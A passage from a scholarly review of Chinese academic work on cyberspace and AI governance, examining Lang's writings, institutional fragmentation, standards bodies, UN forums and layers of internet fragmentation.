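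The consensus was fragile. Afnic, which manages France's .fr domain, reports that several dozen paragraphs of one draft drew objections, and that the compromise that followed, days before the deadline, met a similar reception. The Assembly's president had to intervene. Disagreements could still be heard in the hall on the day, but nobody called for a vote. Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* records continuing tension between the multistakeholder model and state sovereignty, and many speeches about the 2.2 billion people who still lack meaningful internet access.

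Access was the more urgent issue for many developing countries, and the ITU's new task reflects this. The document invites the ITU, as secretariat of a group of UN agencies, to help set up a task force on financing, which will report in 2027. This is very different from managing names and addresses, the role that Russia and China had sought in Dubai for states.

In practice, much of the work is split between the two models. ICANN and the engineers run the internet's core, states regulate what happens on their territory, and governments negotiate security and crime at the United Nations. Lang's picture of two opposing camps describes the diplomacy better than the daily running of the internet. But governments have never agreed on where the boundary between the models lies, and the European privacy rules show how easily a decision under one can change practice under the other. The next high-level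 review is due in 2035.

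## Institutional fragmentation in Lang's later work and in Chinese scholarship

Chinese scholars mostly treat the division of authority over cyberspace as a problem. Some attribute it to rivalry between states, others to how institutions are organised and connected. Lang's later work leans towards rivalry as the explanation. If rivalry is the main cause, redesigning the forums will achieve little until relations between the major powers improve.

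### Great powers in Lang's later work

In 2018 Lang published "网络空间国际秩序的形成机制" ("How International Order Forms in Cyberspace") in the journal *国际政治科学*. Huang Ying (2022), in *新兴技术视域下的网络空间“碎片化”探究* ("The 'Fragmentation' of Cyberspace from the Perspective of Emerging Technologies"), cites it for two claims. One is that great powers are central to building order in cyberspace, as they are elsewhere. The other is that competition between states fragments governance but is also the main force that builds order. A single footnote to Lang covers that whole sentence, so the remark about fragmentation may be Huang Ying's own.

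Huang Ying supports the second claim by arguing that powerful states need a connected network because their influence depends on other countries using the same internet. They therefore have a reason to stop it from splitting completely, even while they compete to control it.

By 2022 Lang was describing cybersecurity governance as a "global dilemma" (全球性困境). Cai Cuihong and Zhang Luyao (2023), in *系统性困境与方向选择* ("Systemic Predicament and Path Selection"), summarise Lang's reasons: attacks are easy to launch and cross borders, security threats are merging, and competition between great powers has intensified. If threats are merging, it is harder to maintain Lang's 2014 distinction between threats that governments fight together and those they compete over.

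### Forums for artificial intelligence

Lang (2025), in *Progressos, desafios e papel da China na governança global da inteligência artificial*, surveys a similar range of forums for AI. The Brazilian journal *Princípios* translated the essay from the English edition of a Chinese magazine. Two UN agencies, UNESCO and the ITU, took up AI around 2010. The OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) and the G20 issued principles in 2019. In 2023 the G7 began its Hiroshima process, the BRICS countries decided to set up a study group, and Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional group that includes China and Russia, made commitments on AI in 2024. That year the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI, and in March 2025 the UN circulated a first draft of plans for a scientific panel and a global dialogue.

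These bodies overlap and none is in charge, but some are linked. The G7, for example, asked to work with the OECD. This fits the definition of a regime complex, though Lang does not use the term. Lang sees the number of forums as progress rather than a problem, and credits the United Nations with leading the process.

Lang sees three obstacles to unified global AI rules. The first is that governments keep changing their own rules, and in early 2025 both the EU and the US were moving towards lighter regulation. The second is that the major powers treat AI as a contest, which Lang thinks is making unified rules less and less likely. The third is military use, where governments tend to put competitiveness and deterrence ahead of negotiation. All three concern what governments want, and Lang says little about how the forums are arranged.

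Lang reports with approval that China wants the United Nations to have a strong role, including a new institution for AI. But China also works through narrower groups. An AI centre for China and the other BRICS countries opened in 2024, and China issues declarations at its own conference in Shanghai. Lang does not ask whether such efforts compete with the United Nations. Lang also writes that China signed the declarations of the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits. That is wrong for Seoul, where the leaders' declaration lists ten countries and the European Union, but not China. The signatories therefore varied even within one series of summits.

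### Blocs and national security

Cai and Zhang, both at Fudan University in Shanghai, are more worried about separate arrangements. They see three trends pushing cyberspace governance towards deadlock. Governments are forming blocs (阵营化). They are also treating more technical and commercial questions as matters of national security, a trend called securitisation (安全化). Rules, treaties and organisations are multiplying until a universal arrangement becomes hard to build, which Cai and Zhang call fragmentation (碎片化).

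They list the signs of fragmentation as parallel treaties, separate participation and low participation, borrowing from research on climate agreements. Cybercrime now has parallel treaties, since states have negotiated a UN convention alongside the Budapest Convention.

The trends reinforce one another. A government that sees the network as a security risk turns to its military allies. Governments outside the alliance feel threatened and tighten their own controls, which confirms the allies' fears. Each side then writes its own rules and restricts the other's data and equipment, which also increases fragmentation.

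Cai and Zhang trace these trends to technical, institutional and competitive causes, to which they give unequal weight. Technical difficulties, such as identifying an anonymous attacker, give states something to work on together. Existing international institutions fit cyberspace badly, but Cai and Zhang think this poor fit mostly transmits or amplifies other pressures and seldom decides the outcome. They want governments to concentrate on controlling competition. This is close to Lang's view, although they give examples and do not measure how much each cause contributes.

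Their account of blocs is less convincing. They distinguish functional blocs, which form to solve a specific problem when wider agreement cannot be reached, from purposive blocs, which serve political or security aims and exclude others. They count regional cybercrime conventions as functional. Their examples of purposive blocs are all Western, including the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance and the Declaration for the Future of the Internet, which the United States and its allies signed in April 2022. Elsewhere, the article lists China's coordination with Russia in international forums as a channel for rebuilding cooperation.

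The distinction depends on motive, which is hard to observe from outside. Cai and Zhang cite a Brookings commentary on the 2022 declaration whose title describes the declaration as "for wavering democracies, not China and Russia". A group trying to win over undecided governments is not simply a closed circle.

Latin America does not fit neatly into opposing blocs either. In *从全球治理的角度看拉美地区网络空间治理及中拉合作* ("Cyberspace Governance in Latin America and China–Latin America Cooperation from the Perspective of Global Governance"), Zhao Chongyang (2020) finds that governments there share China's wish for more influence but differ with China over cyber sovereignty and the model of governance.

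### Whether better organisation would help

In *网络空间技术标准建设及其对国际宏观规则制定的启示* ("Building Technical Standards for Cyberspace and Its Lessons for International Rule-Making"), Geng Zhao (2021) looks for an organisational remedy. Geng compares technical standards, which let devices and networks work together, with general rules about how states and others should behave online. These rules include the GGE reports and the *Tallinn Manual*, a non-binding study of how international law applies to cyber operations, published by a NATO-affiliated centre in Estonia.

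Geng argues that standards have stayed largely unified because companies in many countries contribute to the same products and incompatible versions would raise everyone's costs. Private bodies such as ICANN also control the core resources, so no group of states could soon build a complete alternative. Geng adds that engineers built the internet on common standards from the start, and that other industries now depend on it. Geng expects no more than two or three rival sets of standards, even in the worst case.

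The organisations that write these standards coordinate closely. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint technical committee on information technology. Each has a seat in the ITU's standards section, which takes part in the joint committee's work. In 2001 the three organisations set up World Standards Cooperation to bring their systems closer together.

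At the United Nations, by contrast, a GGE backed by the United States and an open working group backed by Russia worked on the same subject at the same time. Geng calls this "Balkanisation", a word most writers apply to the network rather than to institutions. Geng recommends that bodies making general rules copy the standards organisations by setting up a central council, specialised groups for topics such as crime or encryption, and joint committees that link organisations.

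Some of this has since happened with the Global Mechanism, a single forum with thematic groups. Its early disputes over procedure show that creating one forum did not settle the disagreement, which supports the emphasis on rivalry in Lang's work and in Cai and Zhang's.

Geng also names power and geopolitics as the deeper cause of the stalled rules, which no committee structure can remove. Standards organisations have an easier task because their standards are voluntary and the companies that adopt them usually want their products to work together, whereas a government negotiating limits on cyberattacks may prefer to have no rule at all.

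Huang Ying is less confident than Geng that standards will stay unified. When a new technology appears, companies and governments compete to write the standards for it. Huang Ying argues that the American campaign to keep Huawei out of allied countries' 5G networks obstructed a common standard. So far the outcome supports Geng's view, because countries that barred Huawei's equipment still built their networks to the same 3GPP specifications as China.

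In *国际制度复合体的结构及其应对策略* ("The Structure and Response Strategies of the International Institutional Complex"), Wang Mingguo and Zhu Xingyu (2023) study how institutions connect. Their term, 制度复合体, is close in meaning to "regime complex". They describe such a complex by how far some institutions rank above others, how far their functions differ, and how much they communicate about policy. A strong hierarchy allows unilateral control, a clear division of labour allows institutions to specialise, and good communication allows members to consult one another.

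Wang and Zhu apply this to economic institutions in the Asia-Pacific, using social network analysis to map the links between them. They recommend more communication and warn that specialisation can produce parallel systems. Unlike Raustiala and Victor, they treat hierarchy as variable, so they can examine cases where one institution or state dominates.

Their evidence does not cover cyberspace, but the scheme helps explain Geng's comparison. ISO, the IEC and the ITU divide the work and communicate through shared committees. The GGE and the first open working group covered much the same subject but had rival sponsors. More communication between the two groups might have prevented some duplication, but Washington and Moscow would still have had different aims.

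### When the network itself splits

Huang Ying's article is mainly about internet fragmentation. Huang follows the political scientist Milton Mueller in separating deliberate fragmentation, such as a national firewall, from accidental fragmentation, such as a cut cable. Huang then divides the internet into five layers and judges how likely each is to fragment.

| Layer | Example of fragmentation | Likelihood, according to Huang Ying |
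|---|---|---|
| Content and transactions | Limits on moving data across borders | High |
| Applications | Blocking email or domain name services | High |
| Transport | Restricting the protocols that carry data between programs | Low |
| Network | Blocking numeric addresses, or uneven adoption of a new address system | Medium |
| Physical and link | Cutting the connection | High |

These are Huang Ying's own judgements, based on earlier reports. They also combine different kinds of event. A government can cut a cable or order a shutdown quickly and then restore the connection, while rules on cross-border data may last for decades. The low score for the transport layer fits Nye's high scores for technical standards.

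Huang Ying also counts unequal access as a source of fragmentation. According to the mobile industry's trade association, whose figures Huang Ying cites, 51 per cent of people used mobile internet in 2020, 43 per cent lived within reach of a network but did not use it, and 6 per cent had no coverage. This inequality is serious, but a split in the network is not the reason someone who cannot afford a phone is offline. That person would benefit from cheaper phones and better coverage, not from an agreement between ICANN and the ITU.

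The article connects the two meanings of fragmentation. Huang Ying sees the lack of shared values, agreed international rules and institutional arrangements as the root cause of the network's growing fragmentation. Data is the best example. The American approach leaves control largely to companies, the Chinese approach gives it to the government, and the European approach stresses individuals' rights. A company operating in all three places may have to store data separately or offer different services, even though its users connect through the same protocols.

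That argument is plausible for content and data but weaker for the technical core, which has remained unified even though authority over it is divided. Institutional fragmentation can therefore contribute to internet fragmentation but does not make it inevitable.

Cai and Zhang are less careful to separate the two meanings. They define fragmentation as a multiplication of rules and organisations, but illustrate it with the categories of technical, political and commercial internet fragmentation from a World Economic Forum white paper. A faulty route between networks then counts as fragmented governance, although engineers may be able to repair it without changing the institutions. Huang Ying uses the same categories but applies them to the network, which they were meant to describe.

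### How Chinese scholars use Lang's work

Geng, Huang Ying, and Cai and Zhang all cite Lang's work, and none of them disputes it. In a long footnote on earlier research, Geng lists but does not discuss the 2014 article and a 2018 article on the basic principles of cyberspace governance that Lang wrote with Xu Longdi.

Huang Ying makes more use of Lang. Besides the two claims from the article on international order, Huang Ying cites a 2021 article by Lang on how the internet changes international relations, as an example of scholars noticing that the internet gives new power to groups in society. Huang Ying then says that the effects of newer technologies need more study, without criticising Lang's work on the internet.

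Cai and Zhang summarize Lang's "global dilemma" in one sentence, between similar summaries of two other scholars. They say they will examine how trends develop over time instead of describing the dilemma's symptoms and causes. Their approach differs from Lang's, but they do not say Lang's explanation is wrong.

Three articles are too few to show how widely Chinese scholars read Lang. Similar opinions are not good evidence of influence either. Cai and Zhang, like Lang and Huang Ying, want the United Nations to lead, but this is also the Chinese government's policy, and all of them could have taken the idea from it. Huang was also working at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, Lang's employer, so Huang's citations are weak evidence of Lang's reputation elsewhere.

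None of the three articles credits Lang with the idea of a regime complex. Huang Ying cites Whasun Jho and Youngwan Kim, who wrote in 2022 about regime complexity and competition between states over internet governance. Cai and Zhang cite a 2018 article by Lu Chuanying and John Mallery that applies regime complex theory to AI, but only in connection with the phrase "like-minded countries".
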